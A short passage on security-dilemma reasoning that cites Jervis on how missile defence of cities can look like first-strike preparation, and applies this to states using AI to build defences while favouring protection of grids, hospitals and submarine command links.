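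Some kinds of protection can also frighten a rival. Jervis pointed out that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meaning of defence. Hardening missile silos threatens nobody, but a shield over a country's cities could let that country strike first without fearing retaliation. If A used AI to build such a shield, B might see it as preparation for an attack, even if A only wanted to survive one. A would do better to start by protecting its power grid, its hospitals and the command links to its submarines.
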